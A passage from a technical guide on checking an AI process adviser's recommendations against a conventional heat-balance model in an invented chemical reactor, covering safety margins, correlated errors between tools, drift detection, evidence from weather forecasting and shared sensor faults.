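| 353 °C (from the heat balance) | Outlet 388 °C, 12 degrees below the alarm; 31.0 tonnes an hour | Outlet 390.4 °C, 9.6 degrees below the alarm; 32.0 tonnes an hour |

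Each tool recommends only a temperature that passes in its own model, so the useful forecasts are those from the other tool's model. The AI adviser's recommendation of 356 °C fails in the heat balance, but 353 °C passes in both models. An operator who doesn't know which model is right can choose 353 °C and, by the AI adviser's forecast, lose only one tonne an hour.

In the table, both models match the present outlet temperature with the inlet at 350 °C, but their forecasts differ by 2.4 degrees at 353 °C and 5 degrees at 356 °C. The operator could therefore compare the models by raising the inlet to 353 °C. An outlet temperature that settles near 388 °C would favour the AI adviser's model, and one above 390 °C would favour the heat balance. One result would not be enough to choose between them if either forecast is often wrong by 2 or 3 degrees.

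Plants usually have many limits to watch, in different units. Vyas and Mercangöz put them on a common scale, which for an upper limit is:

margin = (limit − forecast value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

A variable's margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit that triggers a protective action. One check takes the smallest margin of any variable over the next 30 minutes. It rejects a proposal that crosses a limit or reduces this margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. For example, the reactor has a normal outlet temperature of 385 °C and a shutdown limit of 415 °C. An inlet temperature of 356 °C gives a margin of 0.80 on the AI adviser's forecast, which just passes, and 0.63 on the heat balance's forecast, which fails. An inlet temperature of 353 °C passes on both.

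Another of their checks ranks proposals in strict order instead of adding up a score. A proposal that avoids a shutdown always beats one that doesn't, and if both lead to a shutdown, the one that delays it longer ranks higher. The check counts unresolved faults only when proposals tie on those criteria. With a weighted score, enough small improvements could outweigh a shutdown.

### Why a good fit to past data is not enough

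An AI adviser may match past measurements closely and still recommend poor settings. Dake and colleagues trained two kinds of model on data from their simulated plant. One kept the known mass balances and learned only the reaction rates, and the other used a neural network for the whole reactor. They trained 20 copies of each from different random starting points, used each copy to choose the most profitable settings, and ran those settings through the equations that had generated the data.

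The partly physical models that learned from concentration measurements had errors of about 2% on data held back from training, and the full neural networks had errors of about 5%. In the worst cases, however, their settings lost about 30% and more than 50% of the available profit, respectively. The models were not extrapolating, because the training data covered the whole range of settings in the search. Equations of the right form, fitted to a tiny part of the data, gave settings that lost at most 1.28% of the available profit, even with measurement noise.

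These losses are less surprising given that the plant's best profit was only 7.4% of its revenue. A 30% loss of profit is therefore about 2% of revenue, and small forecasting errors can cost that much. The researchers could also check recommendations perfectly by using the simulated plant itself. A real heat balance has its own errors and would catch fewer bad recommendations.

Engineers can test an AI adviser without a physical model by restarting its search from different points. In one study, searches using the plant's equations always reached the same best settings, while searches using the learned models reached several. If an adviser's recommendation changes with the starting point, engineers should distrust it.

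An optimiser makes a model's errors worse because it selects the settings with the best forecast, and some settings look good only because the model is too optimistic about them. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) warns of this problem but reports little harm from it in one test. Controllers using ten neural networks trained on the same data had only slightly higher costs on average than a controller using the physical model, and broke limits slightly more often. One likely reason is that a controller corrects itself with new measurements at every step, whereas a steady-state optimiser may rely on one forecast for hours.

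The AI adviser's forecast may also reflect how people ran the plant rather than how the plant responds to a change. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) cautions that its learned simulator's answers to what-if questions are associations, because the training data came from normal operation rather than experiments. In the invented reactor, operators might always have raised the inlet temperature to compensate for ageing catalyst. The records would then show hotter feeds with no extra heat from the reaction, which matches the AI adviser's forecast. With fresh catalyst, a hotter feed would make the reaction release more heat.

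### The standardised gap

A gap of 5 degrees means little if the two tools are often 5 degrees apart. Engineers can allow for this by dividing the gap by its usual spread. Each forecast is the true value plus an error. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels the true value and leaves the difference between the errors, so the spread of the gap depends on the spread of each error and on how closely the errors move together:

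standardised gap = (forecast 1 − forecast 2) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two tools' errors, and r is the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

A second invented reactor runs hotter than the first. One tool forecasts 412 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the other forecasts 418 °C with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are uncorrelated, the spread of the difference is √(4 + 9), or 3.61 degrees, and the standardised gap is 6 ÷ 3.61 = 1.66. If the correlation is 0.6, the spread falls to √(13 − 7.2), or 2.41 degrees, and the standardised gap rises to 2.49. A threshold of 2 flags only the correlated case.

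A gap of 6 degrees is more unusual when the two forecasts' errors are correlated than when they are not. Errors that move together partly cancel in the subtraction, so the forecasts should normally be close. Engineers who wrongly assume that the errors are uncorrelated will miss some gaps that deserve attention. An error that moves both forecasts by the same amount, such as one from a shared faulty sensor, does not change the gap, so the comparison can't detect it even when engineers use the right correlation.

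The best source for these figures is a period of shadow running, when the plant records both tools' forecasts but nobody acts on them. Engineers can then skip most of the formula, because the denominator is the standard deviation of the past gaps between the forecasts. If one tool always reads a degree higher, they should subtract that offset first. They still need to record the actual outcomes, since they can't tell from the gaps alone which tool makes the larger errors. Gaps from ordinary running may understate how much the gap varies at a setting the plant has rarely used.

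Without such records, engineers can estimate the spread of a physical model's error from its uncertain coefficients. Bikmukhametov and Jäschke do this with their pipe-flow model, adding the variance of its forecasts to the variance of the measurement noise. In the first reactor, plausible activation energies gave outlet temperatures from 393.5 to 398.5 °C. If that range covers about 95% of the possibilities, the standard deviation is about 1.3 °C. This estimate leaves out errors in the flow measurement, the heat loss and the equations, so the true standard deviation is larger, and a standardised gap calculated from 1.3 °C would be too high.

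### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more real errors but also flags more harmless gaps. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 recommendations a year, and the gap between the two tools' forecasts usually follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In 20 of those recommendations, one tool's forecast is wrong by an extra 5 degrees.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Errors missed a year |
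|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds 42 false alarms and catches about 8 more errors. This is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. The cost of a false alarm includes the engineer's time and any production lost while the operator waits. Large gaps are usually more common in real plants than the normal distribution predicts, so engineers should count the false alarms during shadow running instead of relying on the formula.

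The standardised gap should not be the only test. If the first reactor's forecasts had uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 2 and 3 degrees, their 5-degree gap would standardise to only 1.39. A threshold of 2 would not flag it, even though the heat balance predicts an outlet temperature within 4 degrees of the alarm. A plant therefore also needs a rule that flags any recommendation that either model predicts will bring the process too close to a limit. Two very accurate tools can also produce a large standardised gap from a difference too small to matter, which the operator can ignore.

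A study of Slovenia's transmission grid shows that missing answers can create more work than the choice of threshold. Grid engineers run slow simulations of faults to find the critical clearing time, which is how long a fault can last before the generators fall out of step. Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) tested a faster, data-driven method in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*. The method finds other grid states with the same lines in service and reuses their simulated results. If it finds no match, it gives no estimate. They compared its estimates with full simulations for 4,393 states recorded over seven months.

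The screen sent a state for full simulation if any estimate was missing or fell below a chosen limit. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, it caught 97.5% of the states that were below the limit in simulation, but sent 81% of all states for simulation. A perfect screen would still have sent 62%, the share that were actually below the limit. No state was below a limit of 100 milliseconds, but the screen still sent 40% for simulation because of missing estimates. A plant should count missing estimates separately from low ones, because changing the limit won't reduce the number missing.

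### Matching times and delays

Both tools need data from the same moment. If the inlet temperature is rising by half a degree a minute and one tool reads it five minutes after the other, their inputs differ by 2.5 degrees before either has calculated anything.

The forecasts must also refer to the same time. Suppose the first reactor's outlet temperature completes 63% of any change in ten minutes and is rising from 385 °C to 396 °C. An AI adviser that forecasts ten minutes ahead would give about 392 °C and a steady-state heat balance would give 396 °C, even though the two forecasts are fully consistent. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by using a dynamic model or by comparing only the settled values.

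Output and quality figures often arrive late. As Lawrence and colleagues explain, some quality variables are too difficult or expensive to measure continuously, so plants estimate them from easier measurements using models called soft sensors. When a laboratory result arrives, engineers should match it to the forecast for the time the sample was taken. If they use a soft sensor's estimate instead, they add a third model with its own errors.

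They should also confirm that the conventional tool has finished its calculation properly, because a failed calculation could look like a disagreement between the tool and the AI. *GridMind* (2025), a language-model system for analysing power grids, checks that its solver has reached a solution and that power supplied and power used match almost exactly before the language model interprets the results.

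In a test on old data, the tool may use information that did not exist at the time. When Cerar and colleagues restricted their method to earlier grid states, the share of cases with an estimate fell from 73% to 56%. On the cases it could estimate both with and without the restriction, the average error rose by 10%. A plant that tests a cross-check on its historian records should impose the same restriction, or the check will look more useful than it would have been.

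### Catching slow drift

A single large gap may come from a noisy reading. A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several large gaps in a row. Vyas and Mercangöz's fault monitor similarly requires three breaches, half a minute apart. If each harmless comparison had a 4.6% chance of exceeding the threshold, three independent comparisons would all exceed it about once in 10,000 times. But readings taken close together are not independent, because the same disturbance affects them all. False alarms will be more common than that, and engineers may need to space the comparisons further apart.

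Persistence rules are poor at finding small, steady changes. If the standardised gap creeps up from around 0 to around 1, it will rarely exceed 2 three times in a row. A cumulative sum catches this kind of drift by adding up small excesses:

new sum = old sum + standardised gap − 0.5, or zero if the result is negative

The 0.5 subtracted from each gap is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. If the gap stays at 1, each comparison adds 0.5, and the sum reaches a typical alarm level of 5 after ten comparisons. A second sum, with the sign of the gap reversed, detects drift in the other direction.

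An alarm from either sum shows that the relationship between the tools has changed, but not which tool is responsible. The heat balance may be out of date because the catalyst has aged, or the AI adviser may be operating in conditions it was not trained on. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025) describes the second problem in bioreactors, where learned models failed to predict concentrations of substances such as lactate in runs that differed from their training data. Updating the models with new measurements made them much more accurate.

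Any update to either tool can change the normal gap, so engineers need to measure its average and spread again after each update. They should not let software continuously recalculate them from the latest data, because a slow drift would then be treated as normal and never raise an alarm.

### Turning prose advice into a checkable claim

All these comparisons need numbers, which a language model may not provide. For example, no conventional tool can test the advice to "raise the feed temperature slightly to recover some output, and keep an eye on the reactor". A checkable version would be: "At 14:00, raise the reactor inlet set point from 350 to 356 °C. By 15:00, the outlet should settle at 391 °C and output should reach 32 tonnes an hour." This specifies an action, a variable, a value, an expected effect and a time, so the heat balance can be used to test it beforehand and the historian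 data can show afterwards whether it was right.

If the advice gives the size of a change only as "slightly", the operator should ask the AI adviser for a figure instead of choosing one. Otherwise the cross-check tests the operator's choice, and a good result is not evidence of the AI adviser's accuracy.

Requiring the right format from the start is easier. Vyas and Mercangöz's agent can issue at most three commands at a time, from a short list that includes changing a set point and starting a spare pump. Software rejects commands with unknown equipment or out-of-range values before any other check begins. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) similarly uses a language model that writes lists of actions for existing grid-analysis software to test.

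*ADMITBench* asks for more, including the diagnosis, the sources of the evidence, the adviser's confidence and a way to reverse the action. It recommends reporting unreadable answers separately. Otherwise, an adviser could look accurate just because nobody could test its worst answers. It also sets how far ahead the check must look, so advice can't pass based only on its effects in the first few minutes. Waiting, checking an instrument or calling someone more senior can count as valid advice.

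A second language model could read the prose and judge it directly, but the evidence for this is discouraging. In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests where GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the plant stopped 11 times with a language model as judge, 9 times with no check and 5 times with the digital twin. The difference between 11 and 9 could be chance. The judge also approved some actions that came before shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped.

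Once the advice is structured, conventional software can test it and report specific problems. An agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes a change to a simulated grid, runs a power-flow calculation, and checks whether voltages are within 5% of their nominal values and no line carries more than its rated load. The agent repeats this until the grid passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

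*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose set points for temperature, liquid level and feed flow after a fault in a simulated chemical reactor. Each proposal was first tested in a simulation that included the fault, and fixed rules checked the operating limits, the recovery time and how far the temperature and level overshot their targets. GPT-4.1-mini produced an acceptable proposal in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The gap was largest when the cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten of these runs, typically after about two corrections, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four because its proposals kept failing in the simulation.

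A run counted as a success only if the proposal passed the simulation, so these figures measure how often the models could pass it, not how often its results were correct. Like other simulators, this one can test advice only against faults that someone has already modelled.

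## What agreement between the two tools is worth

If the two tools' forecasts are close, an operator will probably trust the AI adviser more. How much more trust is justified depends on how often both tools are wrong at the same time. Agreement between two mediocre tools that seldom fail together can be stronger evidence than agreement between two accurate tools that fail in the same conditions.

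### Independence and covariance

Suppose both tools answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed inlet temperature will keep the reactor's outlet at least 9 degrees below its alarm. Each answer is either acceptable or wrong, and two wrong answers always match. The tools' errors are independent if knowing that one tool is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. In that case:

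P(both wrong) = P(AI adviser wrong) × P(conventional tool wrong)

If the AI adviser is wrong 5% of the time and the conventional tool 10%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time.

Two tools built by different teams using different methods may still not have independent errors, because some operating conditions are harder than others. If the AI adviser is wrong, the plant is more likely to be in a hard condition, so the conventional tool is more likely to be wrong too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed the mathematics of this effect for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their central idea, which is that a randomly chosen program's chance of failing varies from one input to another.

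In a plant, operating conditions take the place of inputs. Let a be the AI adviser's error rate in one condition and b the conventional tool's. A and B are the averages of a and b over all conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If the tools err independently within each condition, both are wrong there with probability a × b, and the overall probability is the average of a × b. The covariance measures whether the two error rates rise and fall together:

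covariance = average of (a − A) × (b − B) = (average of a × b) − A × B

Rearranging this gives:

P(both wrong) = A × B + covariance

Eckhardt and Lee considered programs drawn at random from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. The covariance then becomes the variance of a single error rate across inputs, which can't be negative. Such programs fail together more often than independent ones would, unless every input is equally hard.

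Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, and showed that different design decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. The covariance can be negative if each of two methods does well where the other does badly. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar result for a model of hardware failures. Deliberately different components can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

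Both software models describe an average pair of programs. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that predicting how a specific pair will behave is a separate problem. A plant has one AI adviser and one heat balance, so engineers need to measure how those two behave. The tools' errors may also be linked within a condition, for example through a faulty sensor that both read, which would add to the figure from the formula.

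### An invented example

In this invented plant, 90% of questions come up in normal running and the rest in unusual conditions, such as a start-up or a new feed. The AI adviser is wrong 1% of the time in normal running and 41% of the time in unusual conditions, or 5% overall. The conventional tool is wrong 10% of the time overall, and the table compares three ways of dividing its errors between normal and unusual conditions.

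| Conventional tool's error rate | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are wrong | AI adviser wrong when the tools disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in all conditions | 0.50% | 0.58% | 32% |
| 4% in normal running, 64% in unusual conditions | 2.66% | 2.9% | 24% |
| 11% in normal running, 1% in unusual conditions | 0.14% | 0.16% | 33% |

If the conventional tool has an even 10% error rate, both tools are right on 85.5% of questions and both wrong on 0.5%. They therefore agree on 86% of questions, and their shared answer is wrong in 0.58% of those cases (0.5 ÷ 86). They disagree on the other 14%, and the AI adviser is wrong in 32% of those cases (4.5 ÷ 14).

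With only two conditions, the covariance is the product of 0.9, 0.1, the change in the AI adviser's error rate between the conditions, and the corresponding change for the conventional tool. For the conventional tool that errs mostly in unusual conditions, this is 0.09 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 2.16%. Adding the 0.5% expected from independent errors means both tools are wrong 2.66% of the time. For the conventional tool that errs mostly in normal running, the covariance is 0.09 × 0.40 × −0.10, or −0.36%, which reduces the 0.5% to 0.14%.

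Without a cross-check, the operator relies on advice that is wrong 5% of the time. Agreement with the even tool cuts that error rate to about a ninth of its original value. Agreement with the tool that struggles in unusual conditions cuts it by less than half, although both tools have the same overall accuracy. The correlation between the errors doesn't need to be high to weaken the check this much. It is only 0.33 here, but it makes double errors five times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

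The tool that provides the weakest check agrees with the AI adviser most often, on 90% of questions compared with 86%. A plant that chose its cross-check by how often it agreed with the AI adviser would therefore choose the weakest one.

Error rates also vary greatly with the plant's condition, which the averages do not show. With the tool that errs 4% of the time in normal running and 64% in unusual conditions, only 0.04% of agreed answers are wrong in normal running. In unusual conditions, 55% are wrong, so the operator would be right slightly more often by assuming that an agreed answer is wrong. The AI adviser is wrong 32% of the time overall when it disagrees with the even tool, but this rate is 8% in normal running and 86% in unusual conditions.

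A second AI adviser would be a poor substitute for the conventional tool even if it were more accurate. Suppose the company that built the first adviser builds another in the same way, with the same error rates of 1% and 41%. The second adviser would be wrong half as often as the conventional tool. But the two advisers would both be wrong on the same question 1.69% of the time, and 1.8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 0.58% when the first adviser agrees with the even tool.

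Agreement on a number is usually stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no, because two tools that are both wrong must give the same yes-or-no answer but can give very different numbers. In the table's 2.66% case, if half the double errors involved forecasts too far apart to count as agreement, the share of agreed answers that are wrong would fall from 2.9% to 1.5%.

Engineers can estimate these rates during shadow running if they record what happened. In 1,000 comparisons, they should expect about 5 double errors with the even tool, 27 with the tool that errs mostly in unusual conditions and 1 with the tool that errs mostly in normal running. But if all 1,000 came from normal running, they should expect 1.0, 0.4 and 1.1, so the most dangerous pair would look slightly safer than the others.

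Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Advisory tools that are wrong several times in a hundred are much easier to measure. But the objection would apply to a safety analysis that relies on the cross-check to prevent accidents.

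### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the early 1980s, many software engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and treating the output as correct whenever the two agreed.

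Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and published a full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

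Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 cases of two or more failing together.

Many of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made some of the same mistakes.

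The same data also show that a second program was useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were about 36 times more common than independence predicts, but still 54 times less common than failures of one program alone. Using a second program would therefore have greatly reduced undetected errors, but an engineer who assumed independence would have badly underestimated how many remained.

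Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. The original paper had already dealt with several likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but a company would probably duplicate only its most critical functions. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works, but recommended delaying its use in systems where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

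The experiment mainly shows that keeping developers apart is not enough to make their errors differ, as a cross-check requires. All the students solved the same problem from the same specification, in the same programming language, and how much their methods differed was left to chance. A heat balance and a trained model differ by design, so there is more reason to expect their errors to differ. Still, the engineers who set up both tools could share a mistaken belief about the reactor, such as that a side reaction is too small to matter.

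### Correlated errors between language models

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have revived interest in running several versions of a program, because they make each version much cheaper to write. Recent measurements suggest that a plant would have a weak check if it asked two language models for advice and acted only when they agreed.

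Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing both models with more accurate ones could therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

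The researchers also had some models mark other models' answers. A marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in legal questions, where models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

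AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting, where there are no answer options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with no overall bias cuts the typical error by about 8% if the correlation is 0.77, and by about 32% if it is 0.2.

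These figures cannot be used as the correlation between an AI adviser and a heat balance. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may all give the same wrong answer. A heat balance goes wrong for other reasons, such as a poor heat-loss figure or a missing reaction. Also, many AI advisers are numerical models trained on one plant's records, and none of these studies tested models of that kind.

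The studies apply more directly to conventional tools that a language model helped to make. If one language model writes the rules for a fault-diagnosis program and another acts as the adviser, the rules and the advice could contain the same mistake about what causes low flow. The program would use no machine learning and would look like a conventional tool. An engineer would have to check the rules against the plant's procedures and fault records before treating the program's agreement with the adviser as independent evidence.

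### Agreement by construction

Two tools sometimes agree because one was built to imitate the other. A large simulator can take too long to run for live advice, so engineers may train a fast AI model on thousands of its results. Comparing the two then tests how well the AI model imitates the simulator, but not whether the simulator matches the plant.

Suppose the true activation energy in the invented reactor is 100 kilojoules per mole, but the heat balance uses 69. With the inlet at 356 °C, the outlet would reach 398.5 °C, while the heat balance would forecast 396 °C. An AI adviser trained on the heat balance's results would also forecast about 396 °C. The two forecasts would nearly match, although both would be about 2.5 °C too low.

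The copy's error is the simulator's error plus any error in copying. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the copying errors are uncorrelated with them and have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the correlation between the two tools' errors is 0.99. The two forecasts differ only by the copying error, so engineers would rarely see them differ by more than a degree and might wrongly conclude that both were accurate to within a degree.

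An AI adviser can also learn from an older controller's decisions. If the plant's predictive controller chose the set points for the past two years, an AI trained to reproduce successful operation will tend to recommend what the controller would have chosen. If the controller is then run in advisory mode as a cross-check, the two tools would often agree, even where the controller is wrong. For example, if engineers set the controller's temperature limit too low and never corrected it, both tools would recommend keeping the reactor too cool.

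Two tools built by different methods can still share an error if both are fitted to the same records. As the previous section explained, the AI adviser's forecast of 391 °C could reflect records in which hotter feeds only made up for ageing catalyst and released no extra heat. The heat balance forecast 396 °C because its activation energy came from a different source. If engineers had fitted the activation energy to the same records, the best fit would have been close to zero, and the heat balance would also have forecast 391 °C.

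The operator would have seen two forecasts from different methods agree exactly, yet with fresh catalyst the outlet temperature would still have reached 396 °C. Checking the forecasts against conservation of energy could not have exposed the error, because both tools took their figure for the heat released from the same misleading records.

To keep the check useful, engineers could take the activation energy from a laboratory test or a deliberate step change in the plant. They need separate evidence only for numbers that are uncertain and strongly affect the answer. For example, both tools can safely use the same figure for the stream's specific heat capacity if engineers know it well.

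If both tools read the same faulty meter, repairing it corrects their current inputs. But if both learned an error from the same old records, the error stays until somebody retrains the AI tool and refits the conventional one.

### The evidence from weather forecasting

Weather services have run AI and physics-based models side by side on a much larger scale than any single plant could, and they can compare every forecast with what happened. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a set of 51 AI forecasts alongside its physics-based model on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

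The two systems are related. ECMWF says it trains the AI first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then on its more recent analyses of the state of the atmosphere. ECMWF made ERA5 with its physics-based model, so the AI learned partly from that model's estimates of past weather as well as from observations.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, measured the drawback of this shared ancestry. They compared ECMWF's two models with a physics-based model that the UK Met Office developed separately. They blended the models' temperature forecasts in pairs for sites around the UK from November 2024 to January 2025, giving 80% of the weight to the more accurate model at each forecast range.

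Their calculation expresses a blend's error as the average error of its members minus a reduction that comes from differences between them. The same split works for squared errors. If two forecasts are wrong by +2 and −1 degrees, their squared errors average 2.5, but their mean is wrong by only 0.5 degrees, a squared error of 0.25. If they are wrong by +2 and +1 degrees, the squared errors still average 2.5, but the squared error of the mean is 2.25.

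| Pair of models, forecasting two days ahead | Reduction in error from the differences between them |
|---|---|
| ECMWF AI and Met Office physics | About 12% |
| ECMWF physics and Met Office physics | About 11% |
| ECMWF AI and ECMWF physics | About 9% |

Combining two physics-based models from different organisations produced a larger benefit than combining ECMWF's AI and physics-based models. ECMWF's pair still gave a reduction of 9%, so the AI model was not a copy of the physics-based one despite their shared ancestry. The study can't fully separate the effect of ancestry from that of other differences, such as the Met Office model's finer grid.

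The percentages compare each blend's error with the weighted average error of its members, not with the error of the better member. The blend of the ECMWF AI and the Met Office model still beat both of its members at every range from one to five days. The researchers used results from the test period to choose which model got 80% of the weight, so the blends may look slightly better than they are.

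*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) offers one reason AI and physics-based weather models make different errors. Physics-based models represent small disturbances that grow quickly and eventually spoil the forecast. Training data for AI models leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the AI models learn the usual effect of those motions on larger weather systems but don't reproduce the rapid growth of errors. AI models trained on more detailed data behaved more like physics-based ones but were less accurate.

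Differences between models on ordinary days improve a blend, but a cross-check depends more on whether both models fail on the worst days, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability*, compared ECMWF's physics-based model with a Google model that combines physical equations with learned components. The two models' errors grew in highly consistent patterns for two hurricanes that preceded large forecast errors over the North Atlantic. Across 108 storms, the models had similar patterns of error growth and comparable accuracy.

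This resembles the hard operating conditions in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where one situation is difficult for every forecaster. Two storms are a small sample, though. Google's model also has a physical core and was trained on ERA5, so a purely data-driven model might behave differently. The study did not count how often the two models agreed and were both badly wrong.

Hurricane forecasts are a clearer case of models agreeing on a wrong answer. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested four early AI models on storms from 2023. Adding them to the average of the usual models reduced the error in a storm's predicted position five days ahead by 11%, but adding all four made the combined forecast of wind strength worse at every range.

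The four AI models' wind forecasts differed from each other less than half as much as those of four established models, but they were less accurate than a simple statistical baseline. All four AI models had learned from ERA5, in which the strongest winds are too weak. Their training probably made this worse by penalising large errors heavily. A model that puts a strong storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised both where it predicted the storm and where the storm was, so it can lower its total penalty by predicting a weaker storm. A forecaster who took the AI models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have underestimated the winds.

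These models are now old, but at least one newer system had the same problem. In the 2025 season, ECMWF's AI predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model but showed no skill in predicting hurricane strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind's model did far better overall that year. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that it predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly more accurately than the centre's official forecasts up to three days ahead. A plant should likewise test agreement separately for each kind of advice, because two tools that make very different errors in forecasting temperature might make the same errors in forecasting product quality.

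AI models built outside ECMWF also share its training data. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares models from weather services around the world. Of the six AI models it lists, five were trained on ERA5, and four of those were then trained further on ECMWF analyses. Most of the AI models forecast temperatures that drift too low as the forecast goes on. The German weather service's model, the only one trained on a different reconstruction, doesn't have this drift. The researchers think a mismatch between ERA5 and the later training data may cause the drift. An outsider could mistake similar forecasts from the five organisations that used ERA5 for independent evidence.

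Shared data can also distort the scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that judging forecasts against the kind of data the AI learned from gives the AI an unfair advantage. Plant engineers could make the same mistake by scoring both tools against a soft sensor whose estimates the AI adviser learned from, instead of against laboratory results. The AI adviser would then get credit for reproducing the soft sensor's errors.

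Some weather services now combine the two kinds of model more closely, by continually pulling the physics-based model's large-scale weather patterns towards the AI's forecast. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that this made ECMWF's forecasts more accurate, mainly by reducing large-scale errors. But the adjusted model can no longer provide an independent check on the AI's large-scale forecast. In McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison, Canada's combined model had the same cooling drift as the AI that guided it. A cross-check would need the physics-based model's unadjusted forecast, as with a heat balance that includes a learned correction.

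## When both tools read the same process data

Two tools that use different methods and training data can still both be wrong if they read the same faulty instrument. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate systems fail at once. A cross-check is likely to miss it because the two wrong answers usually agree, leaving the operator no discrepancy to investigate.

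### Faults that reach both tools

A sensor is biased if it always reads too high or too low, and stuck if its reading stops changing. A stuck sensor may be correct at first, but its error grows as the true value moves away from the reading. If the invented reactor's inlet sensor stuck at a correct reading while the feed warmed by half a degree a minute, it would read 10 degrees too low after 20 minutes.

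Conventional tools have no special protection against errors in process data. Özyurt and Pike (2004) point out in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* that the plant measurements optimisers rely on usually contain random errors and occasionally gross errors, which are too large to be ordinary noise and have causes such as a broken instrument or a bad calibration.

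A correct reading can also be mislabeled. If a technician connects another sensor to the inlet sensor's channel, both tools will read that sensor's temperature as the reactor inlet temperature. Plant records do contain mistakes of this kind. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) says that a database of critical alarms at BP's Texas City refinery listed a drum's high-level alarm as "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level". The report does not name the label as a cause of the 2005 explosion there.

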